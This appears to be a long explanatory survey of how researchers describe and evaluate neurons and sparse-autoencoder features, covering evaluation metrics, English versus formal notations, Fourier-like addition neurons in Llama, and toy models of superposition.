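The Quora sentences that activated unit 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone who had seen only one of these collections could have written a confident description that would have failed on the other two.

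Unit 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a unit, but in 14% of random sets. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets of sentences that most activated a random direction. The units in this experiment are coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence. They lack the privileged basis that MLP neurons have, so the result is less surprising and doesn't show that MLP neurons are no better than random directions. It does show that a clear pattern in a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the unit represents anything in particular.

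Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mostly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the space of vectors, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction will then tend to be neighbours, and neighbours have something in common. A different collection has different sentences at its edge. (The researchers also allow for some annotator error.)

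They distinguish this from a direction with the same meaning everywhere. They tested whether a given word becomes steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rises. This was true for 27.0% of word-unit pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both. If the results in the two collections were independent, the expected overlap would be about 6.1%. Most of these relationships apparently hold only within one collection.

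They advise testing every interpretation on several collections of text. The illusion would affect a description in any medium, because it comes from the examples, not the words.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had randomised. In many settings, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a description can be accurate and score well without revealing anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend randomised models as a routine baseline.

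### Which scores can detect a wrong description?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies the question raised by the "2000 and 2001" example to the whole field. It expresses 19 published evaluation methods as comparisons between two lists. One list has the neuron's activation on each input, and the other records whether the description applies to that input. The methods differ in how they get the second list, which inputs they use, and which formula they use to compare the lists.

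The example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The F1 column is calculated from the other two.

| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If a neuron fires on pets, the description "animal" is too broad, but its recall is as high as that of "pet". Precision has the opposite problem, since it doesn't penalize "dog" or "cat" for being too narrow. One of the most common evaluations, asking people whether a description fits a neuron's top examples, measures only recall, so it misses descriptions that are too broad.

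Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks. Both start with a correct description of a neuron and the list of inputs that the description applies to. The missing labels test deletes a random half of these inputs from the list, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test adds as many random inputs as the list already has, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell, averaged over several vision and language models.

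| Score | Half of the labels deleted | Number of labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, uniform sample of inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only 5 of 18 scores, including correlation and F1, passed both checks, on real neurons and on simulated ones. OpenAI's way of choosing excerpts, shown in the last row, fails because concepts are usually rare. If a neuron fires on one input in a thousand, doubling the number of inputs labeled with the concept affects only one more input in a thousand, and a sample with 25 random inputs includes such an input about 2.5% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 for descriptions with high simulation scores.

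They also tested the scores on neurons with known meanings, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranks correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Correlation on a uniform sample did best, at 0.88, followed by F1 at 0.81. Correlation on top and random inputs got 0.66.

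The formula used in simulation is sound, and only the choice of excerpts needs to change. That change would take a lot of compute, because a uniform sample has to be large to contain enough firing to measure.

A score that passes both checks can still be bad, because a description can go wrong in subtler ways than covering half or twice as much as it should. Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as a minimum requirement. The random labels are a reasonable stand-in for real broader categories, which gave essentially the same results when the researchers used them instead.

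### Does a unit fire on new text that fits?

A direct way to test a description is to have a language model write text that fits it and see whether the unit fires. Used alone, this test favours descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron fires on text about pets, text about dogs will activate it every time, so "dog" looks like a perfect description because the test includes no text about cats. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend combining generated text with existing text, as Huang and colleagues did.

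The instructions to the writer also matter. *SAEExplainer* (2026) asks a model for varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that each "unambiguously match the feature description". This is a sensible way to check whether a description works at all, but it leaves out borderline cases, where people are most likely to disagree about what a description covers.

If the unit doesn't fire, the description may be wrong, or the unit may be unreliable even on text like its examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these possibilities by leaving out the description. They give 15 short excerpts that activate an SAE feature to GPT-4.1-mini and ask it for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires. This tests the weakest prediction in the table at the start of this section.

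Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were the problem, the researchers mixed 62 texts that had failed to make a feature fire with real examples and unrelated text. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. For these features, even a perfect description of the examples would wrongly predict that the feature fires on similar texts.

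The true share of such features could be higher. Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened excerpts. This left 2,061 of the initial 10,000 features and probably favours simple ones. They note that the method would work for MLP neurons but haven't tested it on them.

In their preliminary experiments, adding an automatic description to the prompt alongside the excerpts made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to descriptions sometimes being too general and imprecise. They give no figures, so the result is only suggestive evidence about English as a medium.

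Puri and colleagues found a similar problem with a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt". Its description was just "belt", which is too vague for writing text that activates the feature. Such failures were common enough to show up in their comparison of SAE features with neurons in Gemma 2 2B, where clarity averaged 0.57 for the features and 0.67 for the neurons. Purity was higher for the features, at 0.69 compared with 0.61. The features were more specific, but the explainer had more trouble describing exactly what they responded to, so switching from neurons to features can make English descriptions harder to write.

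Existing text can provide a demanding test too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a recent design for SAE features. The explainer model receives up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's range of activations. A different model then predicts, from the description alone, whether the feature fires on passages from separate articles. Some of the passages where the feature doesn't fire are random, while others activate another feature with a similar direction. These harder passages can expose descriptions as broad as EleutherAI's "the word stop". The design also avoids having the same model write and judge a description.

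### How strongly a neuron fires

A phrase like "days of the week" doesn't specify how strongly the neuron responds to each day, or whether it responds weakly to anything else, so a simulator has to estimate both.

In the image classifier ResNet-50, most of a neuron's effect on the model comes, on average, from its weaker activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured this by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recording how much the model's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 100 images that most activated a neuron, out of about 50,000, accounted for an average of only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth accounted for 31%. Strong activations had a larger effect per image than average ones, but there were too few of them to account for most of the total. It isn't clear whether the same holds for language models, where most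 neurons fire much more rarely.

A neuron's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. One neuron in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals, so someone who looked only at its top images would miss the animals. Another responds to birds at every activation level, but more strongly to some kinds than to others.

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron with a mathematical formula that combines English concepts, such as $w_1 \times \text{dog} + w_2 \times \text{pet}$. A second model estimates how likely each concept is to be present in an image, and the weighted sum is the predicted activation. They fit the weights to the neuron's whole range of activations and allow up to ten concepts per neuron. When they replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, their descriptions scored more than three times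 as high as those from earlier methods. Some of that gain must come from length, since the earlier methods gave each neuron a single phrase.

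## What English can and cannot say about a neuron

The formulas that Oikarinen and Weng fit to image neurons are only partly in English. Other researchers have moved further from plain sentences, towards logic, pattern languages and invented words. Whether these are improvements depends on what English already does well and where it fails.

### The case for English

Anyone who reads English can infer from the description "days of the week" that the neuron should fire on "Thursday" and not on "March". Huang and colleagues are sceptical of English overall, but they say one of its main benefits is that people can draw conclusions from a description without first learning a notation.

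English also has an open vocabulary. An explainer model can label a neuron "similes" even if nobody listed similes as an option in advance, while a method that picks from a fixed list can only return the closest item on it. If no single word fits, the explainer can usually use a phrase that does.

Text is easy to search and group. Huang and colleagues picked a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and found that these covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions, or 27%. Phrases also combine freely. Readers understand "weekdays after the word 'on'" without a special rule for joining the category to the condition.

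Language models read and write English at least as easily as people do, so one model can describe a neuron and another can score the description. Van der Ben and colleagues found that rewording a description barely changes its simulation or detection score, which suggests that the scoring model responds mostly to meaning.

Huang and colleagues point out that vagueness is useful because speakers can adjust what a word means as they go, which lets them talk about a complicated world with a fairly small vocabulary.

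### What a stored description leaves open

Huang and colleagues object that English is vague, ambiguous and dependent on context. Vague words, such as "minor" in "minor changes", have no sharp boundary. Ambiguous phrases have several distinct meanings, as "the 2000s" can mean a decade or a century. Context determines whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes the end points, so Huang and colleagues had to choose a reading for their own running example. They remark that such explanations "often need their own explanations".

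In conversation, a listener who is unsure what the speaker means can ask. An auditor could ask GPT-4 to clarify a description it wrote for a database, but without new data about the neuron, GPT-4 would have only the original excerpts to go on.

OpenAI's description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could mean periods alone, or all sentence-ending punctuation with periods as the main example. Only under the second reading would the neuron activate on question marks. "References to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai" has the same problem. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" might cover every word that starts with those two letters, or words with any negative prefix, such as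 "un" and "non".

The drawback is easy to measure for another of their examples, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s". Suppose the neuron has these invented activations: it fires on 1983, 1987, 1994, 2001 and 2006, but not on 1848, 1975, 2014, 2022 or "pizza". The table shows the results of testing three exact readings of the description on these ten strings.

| Reading | Strings covered | Covered strings that make the neuron fire | Precision | Recall |
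|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 and 2000–2009 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1980–1989 and 2000–2099 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Any year, with those decades as typical examples | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 1 |

An auditor would find that the description wrongly predicts firing either never or almost half the time, depending on the reading. "Mostly" also allows a reading that no set of strings can capture, that most of the neuron's firing is on years from those decades. This is true of the ten strings, since four of the five that activate the neuron qualify. But no single string could prove it wrong, and the share would change with the collection of text, since history books mention more years from the 1840s than recent news does.

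Huang and colleagues give examples showing that English descriptions can be ambiguous, but they didn't measure how many wrong predictions this ambiguity causes in practice. They removed ambiguous sentences from their test sets, so the low scores in their audit must come mostly from something else.

### Vague, too short, or no word for it

Critics of English descriptions often run together three complaints that have different remedies.

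"Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" is vague, while "periods, but not question marks or exclamation marks" is exact and hardly longer. To write the exact version, the explainer needs evidence of how the neuron responds to question marks, and the excerpts it saw may not contain any. If they don't, the vague wording reflects missing evidence, and the exact wording would be a guess until someone tests the neuron on question marks.

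"Days of the week" is too short to describe a GPT-2 XL neuron that responds to weekdays only after "on", and also to "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". A sentence that included these details would better predict the neuron's activity.

Longer descriptions can also mislead. In a user study in *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), one feature fired on variants of "expected to". Its English description added that the phrase indicates "anticipation or prediction". One participant took this as a requirement and wrote a sentence about not knowing the meaning of the phrase "expected to", thinking it wouldn't activate the feature, but it did so strongly.

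Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that we lack words for some machine concepts. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. The Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, and that move may reflect a general concept that players have no name for. Researchers have since extracted new chess concepts from a related program, AlphaZero, and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts from machines.

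Hewitt and colleagues concede that English may be able to describe any such concept at length, but they object that this would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". On this account, a longer description would be accurate unless nobody understood the concept yet. In that case somebody would still have to study it, since Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a name lets people refer to a concept without explaining it.

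A follow-up experiment helps separate the effect of short descriptions from the effect of missing words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for Google's Gemma 3 4B, each standing for one of seven styles of answer, such as flattery or a single sentence. They asked the model to describe each new word in English. They then replaced the word with its description and measured the effect on the model's answers. The table shows how far each option moved the answers from the model's usual ones (0%) towards the training examples (100%).

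| | Average over seven styles | Average without the "like" style |
|---|---|---|
| New word | 92% | 90% |
| Long English description | 83% | 92% |
| Best single-word synonym | 39% | 45% |

Single words did much worse than long descriptions, so being short is a serious disadvantage. The new words' advantage over long descriptions comes entirely from one style, frequent use of the word "like", where the new word reached 103% and the long description 32%. English can easily describe this style, so Gemma must have either described it badly or failed to follow the description. A stronger model wrote all the training examples from instructions in English, so the experiment couldn't include a concept that English can't express.

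### Logical formulas and weighted sums

The oldest alternative to ordinary English discussed here joins English words with logical operators. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes neurons with formulas like "(cat OR car) AND white". Some of the image neurons in the study had a coherent meaning, such as tall structures, while others fired for unrelated concepts.

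*CoSy* (2024), a later paper on evaluating such descriptions, explains the procedure for images. The method marks where the neuron is active in each image and compares those regions with regions that people have labeled with concepts. The score is the area the neuron and the formula share, divided by the area that either covers. If a neuron covers 100 pixels, a formula covers 120, and they share 80, the score is 80/140, or 0.57. The search starts with single concepts and adds AND, OR or NOT one step at a time, up to a length the researcher chooses beforehand.

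The logic removes ambiguity about how the concepts fit together, but searching for the best formula takes a lot of computation. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps only the most promising formulas at each step and can miss the best one. The method also needs images in which people have outlined every concept. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) has a model do the labeling instead, which lets users add their own concepts, but any labeling mistakes then affect the formulas.

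A logical formula can't express how strongly a neuron fires. Mu and Andreas's formulas covered only the highest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the search for formulas to several ranges of activation.

Weighted sums express strength more directly. Neuron 1 in the invented layer from the first section had an activation of 2 on a year, 1 on a price and 3 on both. The formula $2 \times \text{year} + 1 \times \text{price}$ reproduces this exactly, while "years and prices" omits the ratio. But sums handle conditions poorly. If a neuron fires on weekdays only after "on", giving a weight to "weekday" wrongly predicts some activation on every weekday. The formula needs a separate concept for "weekday after 'on'", which English can already express as a phrase.

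Oikarinen and Weng's method also needs a list of candidate concepts and, where people haven't labeled the images, a model to label them. They use SigLIP, which matches images to text, after adjusting its outputs to fit labeled images.

### Pattern languages and programs

Boggust and colleagues looked at thousands of features and designed a notation for text around the patterns they kept finding. It has three basic elements. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches the forms of a word, and a "field" matches a category of meaning. Users can put these elements in sequence, allow alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict a pattern to a context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches any time of day followed by "p.m.".

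Semantic regexes were about as accurate as English in describing features of sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with GPT-4o-mini writing and judging both kinds of description. The regexes were shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 for English descriptions from OpenAI's original prompt and 139 for those from EleutherAI's.

Semantic regexes were also more consistent. When the explainer was given different samples of a feature's examples, it produced the identical semantic regex 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for OpenAI's prompt and 0% for EleutherAI's. Consistency makes it easier to find features that do the same thing. But the measure counts only identical strings, so it exaggerates the difference in meaning. "The word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers" count as different even if they mean the same thing.

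In the user study, 24 AI experts read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that shouldn't. Participants separated the two kinds of phrase at least as well with semantic regexes as with English on 9 of 12 features. Every participant who saw the semantic regex for times included "p.m.", but one who read the English description took it to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out. English did better for a feature that fires on weekdays within full sentences. Many participants who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly.

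The notation has other problems. `[:field musician:]` described a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians, but it wrongly implies that the word "guitarist" would also activate the feature strongly. The rules don't specify whether a symbol for "fruit" also matches "Fruit", and language models sometimes misread a notation they have only just learned. Descriptions of features that respond to many unrelated things were still long, incoherent lists of alternatives.

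A program can decide whether a string fits a description if the description concerns the characters in the string, as in Huang and colleagues' tests of descriptions about spelling. The narrowest reading of the description about years would be the pattern `(198|200)\d`, which matches "198" or "200" followed by one more digit. Anyone who runs it on the ten test strings gets the same results.

The pattern also matches the number in "Flight 2003", which isn't a year, and misses "the year after 1999", which refers to 2000. A more elaborate program could handle some of these cases, but no list of character patterns will capture "small or minor changes". A program for that would have to use a language model to judge whether a change is minor, so it would still depend on the English word "minor".

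### New words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose adding new words to a model's vocabulary. Each word in the vocabulary has an embedding, the vector that represents it as input to the network. They add a new word, use it in prompts, and train only its embedding on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rest of the model stays the same, so the model behaves as before when the new word is absent.

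One of the researchers' new words is an instruction to give diverse answers. When they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9 without it, Gemma mostly chose 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding a hidden number even after 100 guesses. Adding the word to the prompt made its guesses much more varied.

Another word stands for what Gemma considers a good answer. The training pairs contrasted answers that Gemma had rated highly with ones it had rated poorly. Gemma then gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers it wrote when the new word was used to ask for "extremely" good ones, and 3.2 when it was used to ask for "extremely not" good ones. The researchers also learned something about Gemma's standards when it refused to help at all with a request for an extremely "not good" tiramisu recipe. They use a new word because "good" would encourage people to assume that the model's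 concept matches theirs. They see the same risk in the label "sentiment neuron", which OpenAI gave to a unit in an earlier model.

People can't read such a word, however. They have to see how it changes the model's answers or ask the model to define it, and the definition can be strange. In the follow-up experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that made it answer in one sentence, although "lack" doesn't mean "brief" to a person. Asking for "a lack answer" still shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

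English that works between models may mislead people, and Bills and colleagues used human raters to check for this danger. Both papers also train their words on examples of whole answers, so neither has produced a word for a single neuron.

### Addition neurons in Llama

A formula describes some neurons' patterns better than a typical English phrase does. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?". They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the model's activations from a months question into an unrelated addition problem, the model answered with the sum from the months question, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

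Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. The researchers found them by locating the directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, then choosing the neurons whose output weights have a large enough component in those directions. The table shows the model's accuracy under different interventions, with offsets of up to 12 for months.

| | Addition | Months |
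|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 95% | 81% |
| Only the 28 neurons active in layer 18 | 86% | 78% |
| The 28 neurons set to zero | 24% | 37% |
| The 28 neurons' activations reversed in sign | 3% | 15% |

As the sum increases, the average activation of each neuron rises and falls at regular intervals. The interval, or period, is 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. An idealised neuron with period $T$ has the activation

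$$a(n) = A\cos\left(\frac{2\pi (n-n_0)}{T}\right),$$

where $n$ is the sum, $A$ is the largest activation, and $n_0$ is a sum at which the neuron reaches it. If $T$ is 10 and $n_0$ is 4, the activation is highest at 4, 14 and 24, and most negative at 9, 19 and 29.

The top examples for this neuron might include "four hours after 10:00", "nine months after May" and "7+7=", which all add up to 14. An explainer model could easily summarise them as "times, dates and arithmetic", which would be almost useless for predicting the activation. "Sums that end in 4" would be much better, but would leave out the negative values. Those matter a lot, since reversing the signs of the 28 neurons' activations did more damage than setting them to zero.

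An English sentence can include all of this, such as "Highest when the sum ends in 4, falling smoothly to its lowest when the sum ends in 9." But that only restates the formula in words, and the words become harder to follow when several neurons work together. In a group of neurons with the same period, the output vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation, add up to an arrow on a circle, at an angle of $360° \times n/T$. The ideal angles for 18 + 4 = 22 are as follows.

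| Period | Remainder when 22 is divided by the period | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 2 | 36° |

The groups with periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit, since 2 is the only even digit that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The longer periods help distinguish 22 from 2 or 12.

The formula also helps predict what happens when a neuron is removed. Two of the neurons have period 2, so they should help the model tell odd sums from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues set both to zero, the model put more probability on the neighbours of the correct answer, which have the wrong parity.

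Earlier work found similar patterns in other models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports periods of around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When GPT-J got a sum wrong, it was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases. The model would make such errors if the short periods gave the correct last digit but it got the rough size of the sum wrong. It would also make them if it added digit by digit, as in written addition, and failed to carry.

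The 28 neurons also have some independent support. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in the layer by their estimated influence on addition answers, and 17 of the 28 were in the top 40. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) finds that fine-tuning the same model sharpens its existing base-10 patterns.

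The formula is still a simplification. It depends only on the sum, but about 17 of the 28 neurons respond to the two numbers separately on the questions about hours, months and weekdays. For example, one part of neuron 8887 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, another part responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five, and the neuron multiplies the two responses. Weekdays don't fit the formula neatly either, because the model seems to number Monday as 5 when it adds, and Feucht and colleagues can't explain why.

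They also studied these neurons only on arithmetic in one model, so the formula may not describe what the neurons do in ordinary text. They didn't score the formula against English descriptions of the same neurons, so we don't know how large its advantage is.

### Why not use a formal language from the start?

Huang and colleagues think a restricted form of English might avoid many of the problems, for example by giving "specifically" a fixed meaning. But readers would need training to understand it, which would remove the main advantage of using English. In that case, they argue, it may be better to choose a formalism that already has exact rules, such as a programming language.

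Boggust and colleagues dispute that the need for training is a serious drawback. Their participants saw only a short explanation of the notation and one example, yet asked more questions about how to interpret the English descriptions than about the notation. But the participants were AI experts at the researchers' own institution, and many probably already knew ordinary regular expressions. If so little training is enough, the case against restricted English is also weaker, because people who can learn what a "lexeme" is can also learn that "specifically" means "only".

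Semantic regexes remove much of the ambiguity of English, but in the same study they only matched English descriptions. If ambiguity caused most of the errors in those descriptions, the regexes should have scored clearly higher, which casts some doubt on how much exactness helps. One explanation is that GPT-4o-mini reads both kinds of description equally loosely. Another is that the tests compared activating text with random text, which rarely includes borderline cases, such as a question mark when the description is "specifically periods". The result shows that ambiguity does little harm on easy cases, but it provides little evidence about audits in which borderline cases matter most.

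The dilemma also assumes that a formal language would be exact throughout, which is true of only some of the alternatives.

| Medium | Example | What determines which inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Logical formula | (cat OR car) AND white | The labels that people or a model gave the images |
| Weighted sum | 2 × year + 1 × price | A person's or model's estimate of each concept |
| Semantic regex | `[:field musician:]` | The reader's understanding of "musician" |
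| Program | `200\d` | The characters in the string |
| Periodic formula | $\cos(2\pi n/10)$ | The sum $n$ |

For spelling and arithmetic, Huang and colleagues are right that one might as well start with a formal language. For most other concepts, a formal language's basic terms, and their vagueness, come from English. The formal language can still define exactly how the terms are connected, which would clarify "specifically periods" but not "minor changes". For "minor changes", a list of borderline examples with the neuron's measured response to each would help more than a new notation.

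Shilov and colleagues use English only to illustrate what groups of neurons might do. They find groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that work together, and GPT-5.6 describes each group and assigns it to a category such as grammar or formatting. They warn that these labels "may be inaccurate or overly broad". To measure how many of the model's predictions a group helps to explain, they switch neurons off and compare the outputs, which doesn't depend on the labels.

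## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

One neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to both weekdays and company names, and many neurons respond to stranger mixtures. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some causes would make the neuron a bad unit to explain, while others would mean only that someone chose a bad English phrase to describe it.

### Why expect a neuron to mean anything?

Training rewards a language model for good predictions, whether or not anyone can interpret its neurons. The main reason to expect interpretable neurons is that the nonlinearity gives an MLP layer a privileged basis.

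Suppose a layer has two neurons whose weighted sums are 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the layer's output has changed. Without ReLU, the two rotations would have cancelled out, as they do in the residual stream.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that asking whether a unit is interpretable makes sense only if the unit belongs to a privileged basis, which they call a minimal condition.

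Early evidence from image models was mixed on whether single neurons are interpretable. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces modern doubts to a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that single neurons seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. But many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly correspond to one visual feature, such as a curve.

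These findings conflict less than they seem to. Comparisons like the one from 2013 depend on people seeing a pattern in the inputs that most activate a direction. People see such patterns easily, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw them even for random directions in BERT. If random directions score well on this test, it can't show much of an advantage for neurons, even if they have one.

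### A neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron is also in InceptionV1. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay for general readers). *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions another image neuron, which fires on poetry and dice.

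*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clean examples of both monosemantic neurons and superposition in language models. Elhage and colleagues think that neurons with one clear meaning are rare in large language models. OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons seem to support this, since only 5,203 (1.7%) explained more than half of the variance in their neuron's activations. But a neuron with one clear meaning can also get a low score if its description is poor.

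The definition of "polysemantic" has the same weakness. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to *seemingly* unrelated features, so whether a neuron qualifies depends partly on who is looking. For example, someone may later notice what cat faces and car fronts have in common.

### Superposition: more features than neurons

The most influential explanation is that a model has more features to represent than it has neurons. Suppose each feature $i$ has a direction $\mathbf{W}_i$ in the layer, and the layer's activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's strength $x_i$. If all the directions are perpendicular, the model can read every feature without error, but a layer with $m$ neurons has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions.

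In superposition, a network represents features as directions that are only almost perpendicular, which allows many more of them than if they were exactly perpendicular. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is present, others seem slightly present too. Elhage and colleagues argue that the extra features can be worth this interference if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Sparse features rarely occur together, so they rarely interfere.

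They demonstrated this with a small network that compresses a list of $n$ features into $m$ numbers and then tries to recover the list:

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ holds the features, $\mathbf{h}$ is the compressed version, and $\mathbf{x}'$ is the network's attempt to recover $\mathbf{x}$. The columns of $W$ are the features' directions, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a set of constants that the network also learns. In the training data, each feature is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

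$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

In the first experiment, 20 features of decreasing importance had to fit into 5 dimensions. Without the ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as every feature was present in every input. As each feature appeared in fewer inputs, the network began to store extra features, starting with the less important ones. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much the same way.

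The first extra features came in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. If feature A is represented as 1 on some axis and feature B as −1, an input with only A gives a reading of 1 for A and −1 for B. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both readings are correct. The scheme fails when A and B occur together, because they cancel and both readings are 0.

### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features to represent in two dimensions. When all five features were always present, it represented only the two most important. When the features were sparse enough, it represented all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

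Say the features are years, recipes, chess, tax law and birdsong, in order around the pentagon. The direction of feature $k$, counting from 0, is

$$\mathbf{W}_k = (\cos 72k°,\ \sin 72k°).$$

When a text mentions only a year, with a feature value of 1, the product $W^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ gives readings of 1.00 for years, 0.31 for recipes and birdsong, and −0.81 for chess and tax law. The ReLU removes the negative readings. Adding a constant of −0.31 to every feature also removes the false positives for recipes and birdsong, but it lowers the reading for years to 0.69.

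Now suppose a text is about both years and chess. Their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points in the same direction as the recipes arrow. With the same constant of −0.31, the network outputs 0.31 for recipes and 0 for everything else, so it misses both features that are present and reports one that isn't.

Such errors are less common when features are sparse. If each feature appears in half of all texts, independently of the others, 81% of texts contain at least two of the five. If each appears in 5% of texts, only 2.3% contain at least two. A network that drops three features makes an error whenever one of those three appears, so in the second case storing all five causes fewer errors, even though the network occasionally confuses them.

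These experiments show that a network can learn superposition in a fairly natural setting. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. They had to choose the features themselves, and nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so nobody can compare the number of features with the number of neurons.

### Describing a neuron in the pentagon

The first coordinate of the pentagon illustrates how superposition would affect a description. The toy model has a ReLU only at the output, and its compressed layer has no privileged basis, so the table shows that coordinate with a ReLU added to make it behave like an MLP neuron.

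| Text about | Neuron 1 before ReLU | Neuron 1 after ReLU | Predicted from "years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| recipes | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| chess | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| tax law | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| birdsong | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

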